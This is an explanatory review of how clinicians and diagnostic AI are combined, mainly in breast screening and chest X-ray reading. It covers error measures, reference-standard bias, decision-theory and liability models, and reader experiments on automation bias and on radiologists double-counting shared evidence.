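# Human oversight and clinical error in AI diagnostic systems

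## Ways of combining AI and clinicians in diagnosis, and how their errors are counted

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical data, most often images, and produces a finding, such as a score for how suspicious a mammogram looks, an outline around a lung nodule or a draft report. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and Knowable Magazine put radiology's share at roughly three-quarters. Hospitals and screening programmes can use the same software in very different ways. The main difference is in human review, in which a clinician checks an AI output before it takes effect and can change it. Breast screening illustrates the range best, because researchers there have tried or simulated nearly every arrangement.

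### One scan, five arrangements

For example, a 58-year-old woman's routine screening mammogram might show a faint density in the left breast, which could be an early cancer or ordinary tissue. The programme must then either recall her for further tests or send her home until the next screening round.

Without AI, one radiologist in the United States typically reads a mammogram and decides whether to call the woman back. Many European screening programmes use two radiologists, and when they disagree, a further human reading, known as arbitration, settles the decision. If a lone radiologist overlooks a density, or both radiologists in a pair do, nobody corrects the error, because arbitration happens only when two readers disagree.

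A programme can instead show the AI's output to the radiologist, so that the two form a human-AI team. The software marks the density or displays a score, and she makes the final diagnosis. The AI can only draw her attention, and she can override it, meaning reject its output. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for manufacturers of such software, distinguishes second-reader use, in which the clinician finishes her own reading before any marks appear, from concurrent use, in which the marks are available throughout. Only second-reader use leaves an unaided opinion that a researcher can compare with the final one.

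The AI can also act as one of two independent readers. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening and found this the commonest design: the AI takes one radiologist's place, and any disagreement between it and the remaining radiologist goes to another human. Either reader can therefore reopen the other's decision, but a person has the last word on every contested scan. If both pass the density as normal, the woman goes home and no second human has looked. The details vary more than the label suggests:

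- Some designs recall the woman if either the AI or the radiologist flags her scan. Nobody can then withdraw an AI false alarm before the recall.
- *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) compares a version in which any agreement between AI and radiologist stands with a stricter one in which only agreement not to recall stands.
- In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI comes after the usual human readings. If the humans clear a woman whom the AI flags, senior readers look again, so the AI can add a recall but never prevent one.

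The fourth way is sorting, in which the AI scores every scan and the score determines how much human reading follows. In what Sossavi and colleagues call gate-keeper triage, the lowest-scoring scans count as normal without any human reading, and radiologists read the rest. Decision-referral triage also automatically recalls the women whose scans score highest. In risk allocation, one radiologist reads each low-scoring scan and two read each high-scoring scan. If the faint density scores low, a gate-keeper system sends the woman home and no clinician can correct the mistake, whereas under risk allocation a radiologist still reads her scan.

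The last arrangement is AI alone, in which the AI's output is the diagnosis or report and no clinician checks it for that patient. Sossavi and colleagues treat this as a technical benchmark with no direct clinical counterpart in breast screening, though some systems in other areas of medicine already work this way.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several of these arrangements. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) uses it for the continued involvement of professionals who review outputs, and correct them where necessary, before they influence care. It also applies the phrase to radiologists who label images during software development, which protects no particular patient. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes a "case allocation" model, proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research, in which AI manages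 some cases entirely, radiologists manage others, and both work on the rest. A hospital using that model has humans in the loop, even though no human reviews the scans that the AI clears on its own. Human oversight therefore has to be judged for each patient, by whether a clinician saw the output before it took effect and could have changed it.

### When the reviewer leans on the machine

Allowing clinicians to correct an AI does little good if they do not do it well. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician in such systems the "final filter" and cautions that this arrangement depends on effective, consistent review, which people do not always provide.

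The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) traces the idea to human-factors research in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) uses a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which treats automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, the AI leaves a density unmarked and the radiologist misses it, though she would have noticed it on her own. In a commission error, the AI marks harmless tissue and the radiologist recalls the patient despite evidence that the tissue is harmless. AHRQ distinguishes both from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. Some writers, however, use "complacency" only for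 trust in an AI's missed findings.

Clinicians can also make the opposite error and override an AI that was correct. Both errors require the clinician to see the AI's output, so an arbitrator who sees it can make them, but a radiologist who reads without it cannot.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, pass through one of these arrangements. The numbers are invented.

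| Result | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Negative | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The four patients who have the disease but received a negative result are missed cases, or false negatives. The 49 patients without the disease who received a positive result are false alarms, or false positives. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who receive a positive result, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who receive a negative result, here 931 of 980, or 95%.

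Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Three in four patients who receive a positive result are healthy, even though the process gives 95% of healthy people a negative result, because healthy people far outnumber those with the disease. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same process produces 160 correct positives and 40 false alarms, so the positive predictive value rises to 80% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. For this reason, the FDA warns against taking predictive values directly from test sets that researchers have enriched with diseased cases.

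Screening studies often also use the recall rate and the cancer detection rate. The recall rate is the share of all patients whom the programme calls back (6.5% in the table, counting every positive as a recall), and the cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens (16 in the table). Researchers can calculate both without knowing about the four missed patients.

Most image-reading AI produces a score and calls a case positive when the score is above the operating threshold. A service can lower the threshold without changing the software, which might raise the number of detected patients from 16 to 18 but double the false alarms from 49 to 98. The area under the curve, a common summary figure, describes performance across all possible thresholds, but a clinic has to work at one of them.

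The choice of threshold can also determine the result of a comparison. Some researchers use the vendor's default. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, set one threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity and another to match their specificity. Tuning the threshold afterwards on the same cases used for the test makes the AI look better than it is. Even a carefully chosen threshold may not work well in a different setting. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, examined what happens when a programme sets the threshold using women whose ages differ from those of the women it screens, or images from another manufacturer's machines. Radiologists also have something like a threshold, but it can't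 be fixed at a number, and it may shift when they suspect that a test contains an unusual amount of disease.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Overall accuracy is the share of all patients that a process classifies correctly, which is 947 of 1,000 in the table. It is a poor measure when disease is rare, because a process that classified everyone as disease-free would score 98% and miss all 20 patients with the disease.

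Accuracy also does not show the error pattern: how many errors are missed cases, how many are false alarms, and which patients they affect. A second process that missed ten patients and raised 43 false alarms would make 53 errors, as many as the process in the table, so its accuracy would be identical. But it would send six more people home with undetected disease and put six fewer healthy people through unnecessary tests.

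A radiologist and an AI with equal sensitivity and specificity can still miss different patients. If both miss the same four of the 20 patients, neither gains anything from the other's reading. But if each misses a different four, replacing the radiologist with the AI would catch the four the radiologist missed but miss four others, without changing any figure in the table. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, makes a similar point in Knowable Magazine with a hypothetical AI that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%. He argues that the radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed.

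A second reader is valuable because the two readers make different errors, but resolving their disagreements takes extra work. If their false alarms also fall on different people, recalling everyone whom either reader flags would find all 20 patients with cancer, along with 98 false alarms. Recalling only those whom both flag would remove every false alarm but find just 12 of the patients. An arbitrator who reads only the disagreements would have to pick out the eight scans with cancer from 106. Whether human review improves on AI alone depends heavily on how well the arbitrator does this.

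The kind of disease missed matters to patients as much as the number of cases. Missing four slow-growing tumours that the next screen will catch does less harm than missing four aggressive ones. The *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* (2022) therefore treats sensitivity alone as insufficient and calls for evidence on the spectrum of disease detected and on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. It also stresses specificity, because false positives cause anxiety. If one process missed cancers mainly in women with dense breasts, a programme-wide average would hide that too.

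### How researchers establish the truth

All these figures depend on a reference standard, the procedure for determining which patients had the disease. The FDA lists several acceptable bases for it, including biopsy, follow-up examinations and the judgement of reviewing clinicians, each of which can bias a comparison between humans and AI.

Biopsy is the most reliable way to confirm cancer, but only some patients have one. When researchers run an AI on old mammograms, the original radiologists have already determined which patients had further tests. Cancers in the patients they recalled were confirmed by biopsy, but a cancer that only the AI flags has no biopsy to confirm it and is counted as a false alarm unless it is found later. This is called differential verification, because different patients get different reference standards. Verification bias arises when an analysis includes only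 patients whose disease status was confirmed. Both can favour the radiologists over the AI.

Follow-up corrects part of this problem, but the result depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the radiologist cleared the woman with the faint density, the AI scored her scan above the threshold, and doctors diagnosed cancer in the same spot 30 months later. One or two years of follow-up would count the AI's reading as a false alarm, while three years would count it as a cancer that the radiologist missed. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) counts cancers confirmed in tissue at screening or within 24 months, in line with common registry practice, and adds a separate analysis with several more years of follow-up. Schurz and colleagues compared periods from one to four years and chose three because it was the shortest that did not favour the radiologists.

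*VAI-B* (2023) describes a Swedish platform for testing breast AI and explains the trade-off in extending follow-up. Longer follow-up reduces the bias towards cancers that radiologists could see, but makes it less certain that the cancer was there when the woman had her scan. A radiologist who correctly saw nothing may then be recorded as missing a tumour that grew later, and the AI may get undeserved credit. If researchers score whole examinations and ignore location, a false alarm in one breast counts as a success when cancer later appears in the other. Many studies avoid these problems by counting only cancers detected at screening, as six of the 13 reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues did.

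Where neither biopsy nor follow-up is practical, researchers often use the judgment of an expert panel as the reference standard. If the panel reads the same image as the AI, and the AI detects a real abnormality that no human can see, the study counts the detection as a false positive. The study can also overstate the AI's accuracy, because an AI trained on similar experts' labels may make the same mistakes as the panel, and those mistakes then count as correct answers. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental AI, notes that the main reporting guidelines require authors to describe the reference standard but do not require them to say whether it was independent of the test. A paper can therefore follow the guidelines fully and still score the AI against another reading of the same image.

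### Three questions and the evidence on them

Decision theory offers predictions about whether removing human review changes which errors a diagnostic process makes. Screening studies in which AI replaces a human reader test some of these predictions. Many of these studies are retrospective and need a decision for every scan on which the AI and the radiologist disagree. They commonly use the original arbitration decision or, if there was none, the original second reader's decision. The arbitrators and second readers had not seen the AI's opinion, so their decisions don't show how it would have influenced them. Systems that already report results without human review provide evidence from clinical use.

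Reader experiments are the most direct way to study how clinicians interpret what an AI reports. The same clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI. If this takes separate sessions, the FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between them so that memory of the cases fades. The weakness of these experiments is that radiologists perform differently when no patient depends on the answer, which the *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* calls the laboratory effect. Randomised trials and records of routine care are closer to practice, although records give researchers less control over which patients and clinicians they are comparing.

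Accuracy figures cannot show whether doctors and patients act differently on an AI's output than on the joint output of a clinician and an AI. Two results with the same positive predictive value may lead to different treatment if the treating doctor or the patient trusts one source more than the other. Researchers study this difference through experiments on treatment decisions.

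## What decision theory predicts when the human reviewer is removed

Once an AI has classified a scan, a reviewer can change the result in only four ways. She can reject a false alarm (with probability *a*), reject a correct alarm and so miss a case (*b*), add a case that the AI missed (*d*), or add a false alarm of her own (*e*). Removing the reviewer eliminates all four, so a programme has to weigh her corrections against her mistakes.

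### The four rates

Let *s* be the AI's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of healthy patients it flags. The AI flags a share *s* of the patients with the disease, and the reviewer keeps 1 − *b* of those. It misses the other 1 − *s*, and she recovers *d* of them. The same reasoning for healthy patients gives the second line:

- Team sensitivity = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*d*
- Team false-alarm rate = *f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*e*

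This example uses 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and invented rates of *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.01. The AI alone finds 90 of the 100 cases and raises 990 false alarms. The reviewer wrongly rejects nine of the 90 correct alarms and recovers three of the ten missed cases, so the team finds 84. She also dismisses 693 false alarms and adds 89, which leaves about 386. Without her, the AI finds six more cases but raises about 604 more false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra case.

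Human review raises sensitivity only if *d*/*b* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). If the AI finds 90% of cases, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to recover a missed case as to reject a correct alarm. If it finds 95%, she must be more than 19 times as likely, because there are fewer misses to recover and more correct alarms to lose. Review reduces false alarms if *a*/*e* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*, which is also nine here. For the reviewer in the example, *a*/*e* is 70 but *d*/*b* is only three, so her review reduces false alarms but also lowers sensitivity.

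### What a positive result means for treatment

The positive predictive value is about 8% for AI alone (90 of 1,080) and 18% for the team (84 of 470). Whether that difference matters depends on the treatment threshold, the probability of disease at which treating a patient does as much good as harm on average. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 10%. A doctor should then treat after a positive result from the team, but order another test or wait after a positive result from AI alone.

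Suppose she treats positives from the team and positives from the AI alike. If each sick patient treated adds nine points and each healthy patient treated subtracts one, treating the team's positives scores 370 points. Treating the AI's positives scores −180, which is worse than the zero points for treating nobody.

The team's positive results come from two groups of patients. The reviewer confirmed 378 of the AI's flags, and 81 of those patients (21%) have the disease. She added 92 patients on her own, and only three of them (3%) have it. A doctor who knew which group a patient belonged to would treat only the first group, but a report that gives only the final result doesn't distinguish between them.

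### Resetting the AI's threshold

This comparison is unfair to the AI working alone, because a programme can tolerate a low operating threshold when a reviewer filters the alarms but would normally raise it without her. How many more cases the AI would then miss depends on how its scores are spread. In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) assume that the scores of healthy and sick patients follow two bell curves of equal width, which held for eight of the 18 algorithms they studied. Under that assumption, the AI's sensitivity and false-alarm rate in the example are enough to calculate both rates at any other threshold.

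| Process | Cases found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 84 | 386 | 18% | 370 |
| AI alone, original threshold | 90 | 990 | 8% | −180 |
| AI alone, same sensitivity as team | 84 | 578 | 13% | 180 |
| AI alone, same false alarms as team | 79 | 386 | 17% | 320 |
| AI alone, highest treatment score | 64 | 132 | 33% | 440 |

(Treatment scores are rounded to the nearest ten.)

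With sensitivity matched, the team's advantage shrinks from 604 fewer false alarms to 192, and the probability of disease after a positive result from AI alone now exceeds the 10% treatment threshold. At its best threshold, AI alone outscores the team at its original threshold. If the team also reset its threshold and the reviewer's four rates stayed the same, its best score would be about 490. The gap between the team and AI alone would then be about 50 points, down from 550 when both used the original threshold.

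In practice the four rates would probably change, since a reviewer who sees only highly suspicious flags has less reason to reject them. The best threshold also depends on how much harm a missed case causes. AI alone reaches its score of 440 by missing 36 of the 100 cases, which few cancer screening programmes would accept.

### Correlated errors

If the reviewer judged sick patients independently of the AI, she would call the same share of them positive whether or not the AI had flagged them, and *d* would equal 1 − *b*. In the example, she calls 90% of the flagged patients positive but only 30% of the unflagged ones.

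Some tumours may be too faint for either reader to detect. A radiologist who finds 84% of cancers unaided would catch about eight of the ten the AI missed if their errors were independent, but perhaps three, or none, if both struggle with the same images. Automation bias also lowers *d*, through omission errors. The four rates cannot distinguish automation bias from correlated errors, but recording the radiologist's unaided reading before showing the AI's result can help. Correlation can also lower *a*, when both readers mistake the same harmless shadow for a tumour.

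Agreement between a doctor and an AI is stronger evidence of disease when they judge independently. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI always reacted to the same feature of the image, the second flag would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%.

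In a general model, Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human reviewer already has. An ideal reviewer allows for the overlap and always gains from seeing the AI's output, though less as overlap rises. A reviewer who treats the AI as an independent source counts the shared evidence twice. For this reviewer, the effect of assistance is the value of the AI's new information minus the loss from misusing the AI's output, which can make the overall effect negative.

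Their predictions depend on the overlap:

- When it is low, the team does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse, a stronger one helps her, and a stronger one still should work alone.
- When overlap is high, assistance is never the best option, and the best arrangement goes straight from human alone to AI alone.

A radiologist and an AI reading a single X-ray seem to have largely overlapping evidence, and Amin and colleagues use this as their example of an AI that adds little for an expert. But a radiologist who also knows the patient's history or has earlier scans has evidence that the AI may lack. The prediction that AI alone eventually performs best also assumes that people never get better at using AI. The model does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms, because it measures errors in estimating a continuous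 quantity.

### AI as gatekeeper or second opinion

The order of the two readings can matter even when neither reader's accuracy changes. Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, compare a specialist working without AI with two ways of adding it. The AI can be a gatekeeper, which goes first and sends only the patients it flags to the specialist, or a second opinion, which comes after the specialist's diagnosis. In the four-rate model, gatekeeping sets *d* and *e* to zero, because nobody looks again at the patients the AI clears.

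Dai and Singh assume that the first diagnosis acts as an anchor. When the second disagrees, the specialist adopts it with a probability that depends on how likely each reader is to be wrong. If the AI says positive and she says negative, her negative prevails with probability

(1 − *p*)(1 − AI specificity) / [*p*(1 − specialist sensitivity)],

capped at one, where *p* is the patient's probability of disease before either reading. In their numerical example the AI has 97% sensitivity and 62% specificity, and the specialist has 77% and 95%. For a patient with a 10% risk, the specialist's negative always prevails. At 80% it prevails only 41% of the time, so the AI's alarm often stands even though she disagrees.

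The paper proves that a second opinion never leads to more missed diagnoses than gatekeeping, and that gatekeeping never leads to more unnecessary treatment than a second opinion. Its conclusion reverses these effects, but the proofs support the version given here. Gatekeeping can miss fewer cases than the specialist would without AI, because a correct alarm sometimes overrides her mistaken negative. With the accuracies above, though, this happens only when a patient's risk exceeds about 65%, far above the risks seen in screening.

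Their most surprising result is that it can be best not to use AI for patients at intermediate risk. If a missed diagnosis is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, gatekeeping is best below a risk of 31%, a second opinion is best above 35%, and not using AI is best in between. But the options differ little in that range. At a risk of 33%, their formulas give an expected cost of 13.1 without AI, 13.2 with gatekeeping and 13.5 with a second opinion. When the two errors are about equally bad, the range can disappear.

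Dai and Singh also simulated the choice with data from 210 patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma. With missed cases again costing three times as much, a highly sensitive AI used as a second opinion cut expected costs by 38% to 68% compared with no AI. That reduction depends heavily on the assumption that specialists detect only 60% of cases. With highly sensitive specialists, giving every patient an AI reading could raise costs. The model also treats the two readers' errors as independent, which makes the AI look better at catching cases the specialist misses than it would be if both missed the same patients.

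### Experts alone, delegation or full automation

Both of Dai and Singh's AI pathways keep some role for the specialist. Ahsen and colleagues consider full automation in a cost model of US mammography. They compare it with radiologists working alone and with delegation, their name for gate-keeper triage, in which the AI clears the low-scoring scans.

They count the costs to the healthcare organisation: $167 for a radiologist's reading, between $1,224 and $2,612 for following up a recalled woman, an expected legal cost of $756,156 or $1,157,866 for each missed cancer, and a charge for the AI. They calculate the best threshold separately for each use of the AI. Referring a healthy woman's scan to a radiologist costs about $283 on average at the lower follow-up price, including follow-up when the radiologist wrongly recalls her, whereas an automated recall costs at least $1,224. The AI can therefore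 send a radiologist many doubtful scans that it should not recall by itself.

Ahsen and colleagues tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms and 18 algorithms from a public contest, after adjusting the sample to a cancer rate of about 0.13%. Delegation with the best algorithm was the cheapest strategy. When AI and legal costs were low, it cost $343.69 per mammogram, 31% less than the $497.92 for radiologists alone. When those costs were high, it saved 17.5%, and delegation was worthwhile with only the four best algorithms.

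Several things could overturn this ranking. The contest algorithms were weak by current standards, and none met the contest's goal of beating the radiologists. In the model, full automation always becomes cheapest once AI performance passes a certain level, and that level rises with the radiologists' skill. If an AI's errors carried higher legal costs than a human's, organisations would have more reason to use radiologists. The formulas assume independent errors. The test on real scans does not, but it favours the two AI strategies because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same scans they used to calculate costs.

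The model also bases the cost of a missed cancer on the lawsuit it may cause. A health service that valued the harm to the patient differently would choose different thresholds, and perhaps a different strategy.

### How liability changes the AI itself

Liability affects how much a developer invests in an AI's accuracy, which Ahsen and colleagues take as given. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a developer who chooses the AI's accuracy and price, and a user who chooses how much effort to put into checking. In its medical example, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill, and the doctor's effort can reveal whether treatment would help the patient if he is ill.

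The doctor treats only if the AI's prediction favours treatment and she learns of no reason against it. She can veto treatment but never add a case, so *d* and *e* are again zero. Unlike a radiologist who rereads the scan, she learns nothing from her effort about whether the AI is right, so she rejects correct and false alarms at the same rate. Her veto is useful only because it spares patients a treatment that would not have helped them.

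If the doctor judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable produces the best outcome. She checks as much as is worthwhile. The developer also has reason to invest the right amount in accuracy, because the doctor would pay less for an AI that exposed her to more lawsuits.

This result does not hold under automation bias. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor believes it is right 95% of the time. She thinks errors are half as common as they are, so she sees half the benefit in checking. The developer invests too much in improving the AI if her confidence rises faster than its true accuracy, because each improvement then sells for more than it is worth, and too little if her confidence rises more slowly.

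Moving some liability to the developer may help, but it does not necessarily make the AI more accurate. If the developer would otherwise overinvest in accuracy, the change makes the AI less accurate, which brings accuracy closer to the best level. The doctor then has more reason to check the AI because it is less accurate, but less reason to check because she bears less of the liability, and either effect can be larger. Obidzinski and Oytana also assume that the developer has no competitors and that both the developer and the user can pay any damages.

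In an earlier model from *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), the developer can invest in widening the range of situations that the AI handles without a human, so the extent of human review is partly a commercial decision.

### When the reviewer's behaviour changes

A reviewer's rates can change with the workflow, but all the calculations with four rates treat them as fixed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI withheld some predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions overall but increased false negatives. A programme therefore cannot assume that values of *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* measured in one workflow will hold in another.

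In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. Under the best policy in their study, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and humans decided the uncertain ones after seeing the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond the gain from automating the confident cases. These results support delegating confident cases to the AI in principle, but the experiment was on online fact-checking, where human and AI knowledge overlap differently than in radiology.

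A doctor's reduced effort can cause harm even if she interprets the AI perfectly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a decision-maker who sees AI advice and then decides how much of her own effort to spend gathering more information. They prove that the advice cannot make her final decisions worse on average when there are only two possibilities, such as disease or no disease, even if she investigates less, but that it can when there are three. In their example, treatment greatly helps patients with severe disease, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms those with a contraindication. The AI's advice can make the doctor sure enough to stop investigating, even though the tests she would otherwise have done were worth more to the patient than the advice. Models that sort patients only into sick and healthy, including the four-rate model, cannot represent this kind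 of harm.

They also cannot show which patients the errors affect. If the three cases the reviewer recovers are aggressive cancers and the nine she rejects are slow-growing, patients could be better off with her despite the team's lower sensitivity.

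## Experiments on how clinicians read AI findings on medical images

Whether human review improves on an AI depends partly on how often radiologists accept its wrong suggestions or reject its correct ones. These rates cannot be derived from theory, so reader experiments measure them by controlling what radiologists see. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They first circulated the results as a working paper in 2023 and have since revised the analysis.

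### An AI that moved radiologists without improving them

Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, used only the image and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. The radiologist used a slider to give her own probability and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

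Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare one radiologist's readings of the same scan under different conditions. They measured accuracy as agreement with a reference standard, the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists who saw both the X-ray and the history.

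By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates was more accurate than 86% of them, so those estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. But when the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the average gap between their estimate and the AI's shrank by 18%, while their estimates came no closer to the experts' verdict and their readings took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

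The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI predicted a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the predicted probability was intermediate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the readings of those who had already been confident, usually correctly, that the scan was clear.

### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

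To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = AI weight × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + own weight × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. An ideal reader gives both terms a weight of one and calculates the likelihood ratio after allowing for what she already knows. The radiologists behaved as if they gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88.

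Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI then gives a prediction that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, based on evidence she doesn't have. Her estimate should rise to 69%, but with the measured weights it rises only to 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect, which is the reverse of automation bias. On its own, it would still leave her better off than without the AI, because her estimate moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

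The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence of an abnormality, because it is three times the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist has noticed a shadow and put the probability at 70%. The AI usually gives a high score to scans that look this suspicious to a radiologist, so a score of only 30% may be a sign that the shadow is harmless. If so, she should lower her estimate. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she instead raises her estimate, to about 75% with the measured weights.

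The researchers checked this explanation by sorting the unaided readings into three groups:

- In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would push the estimate in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI moved these estimates 4.2 percentage points further from the experts' verdict.
- In 25.1%, it would push the estimate in the right direction without overshooting. These estimates moved 9.5 points closer.
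- In the other 52.4%, the direction would be right but the radiologist might overshoot. These estimates moved 3.2 points further away.

Weighted by the size of each group, the effects nearly cancel, leaving a net worsening of about a fifth of a point.

Underweighting the AI limits the damage from double counting. In the example of the shadow, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap would raise her estimate to 90%, not 75%. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more could therefore do harm. Amin and colleagues predicted this loss for a reviewer who counts shared evidence twice.

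The explanation for these mistakes is less certain than the finding that the AI did not help on average. It relies on a fitted model that Agarwal and colleagues did not include in their pre-registered plan. The model assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything in the image that both she and the AI detected. It also describes a typical radiologist, but 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

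### Dividing the scans between radiologist and AI

These results give little support for having radiologists and the AI read the same scan together. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists did better if they saw its prediction, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them worse, so the prediction should be withheld in those cases.

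Agarwal and colleagues turned this into a rule for assigning scans. They assumed that an AI reading is free, that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed case, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' follow-up choices. For airspace opacity, a broad category of shadows in the lung, if a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should read almost every scan. If missed cases are very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of readings, mostly without seeing the AI's reading. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the policy with the fewest costly errors would save $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per patient.

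The answer changes if radiologists combine the evidence ideally. Even at $10,000 per missed case, the AI would still read 21% of scans alone, but a radiologist would read the rest with the AI's help. The case for having radiologists and the AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes, which better training or a better display might correct. It may also depend on the task. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, the best policy showed people the AI's prediction in uncertain cases.

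The rule also has clinical limitations. It applies to one abnormality at a time, whereas a radiologist has to report everything on the scan. Few scans had an AI score above 80%, so the experiment provides much better evidence for letting the AI clear normal scans than for letting it diagnose disease. Radiologists may also read scans differently if they know they receive only the doubtful ones.

### Assisted clinicians compared with the AI alone

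Most reader studies compare how well clinicians do with and without AI. A hospital that could use the AI alone also needs to know how assisted clinicians compare with it. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, made both comparisons in six clinical settings, using 8,723 readings, each by one clinician of one case. In every setting, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians and lower than the AI alone.

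Their score measures how accurate a clinician's probabilities are. A clinician who gives a 60% probability of disease to a patient who has it scores 84 out of 100, and one who gives 80% scores 96. The table shows the differences in points, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors that Khosravi and Huo report.

| Setting | Assisted minus unaided clinician | Assisted clinician minus AI alone |
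|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, separate sessions, no history | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | −1.8 (−2.8 to −0.7) |
| Chest X-ray, separate sessions, with history | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) |
| Chest X-ray, AI shown second, no history | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | −2.5 (−4.2 to −0.7) |
| Chest X-ray, AI shown second, with history | 1.1 (−0.4 to 2.5) | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.1) |
| Melanoma, AI support | 8.4 (6.3 to 10.5) | −2.1 (−4.2 to 0.1) |
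| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 7.1 (5.0 to 9.2) | −3.3 (−5.4 to −1.2) |

The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of the gains over unaided clinicians could easily be zero, and one of the deficits against the AI could just barely be zero. The settings are also not independent, because all four chest X-ray rows reuse the data of Agarwal and colleagues and both melanoma rows come from a single study of skin images. The table therefore contains two experiments, and only the melanoma one is new evidence.

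The small chest X-ray gains are compatible with the finding of no average benefit. Khosravi and Huo used a different measure of error and left out the 159 radiologists who saw each patient only once. The clinicians in their analysis also saw some cases more than once, so part of a gain could come from seeing a case again.

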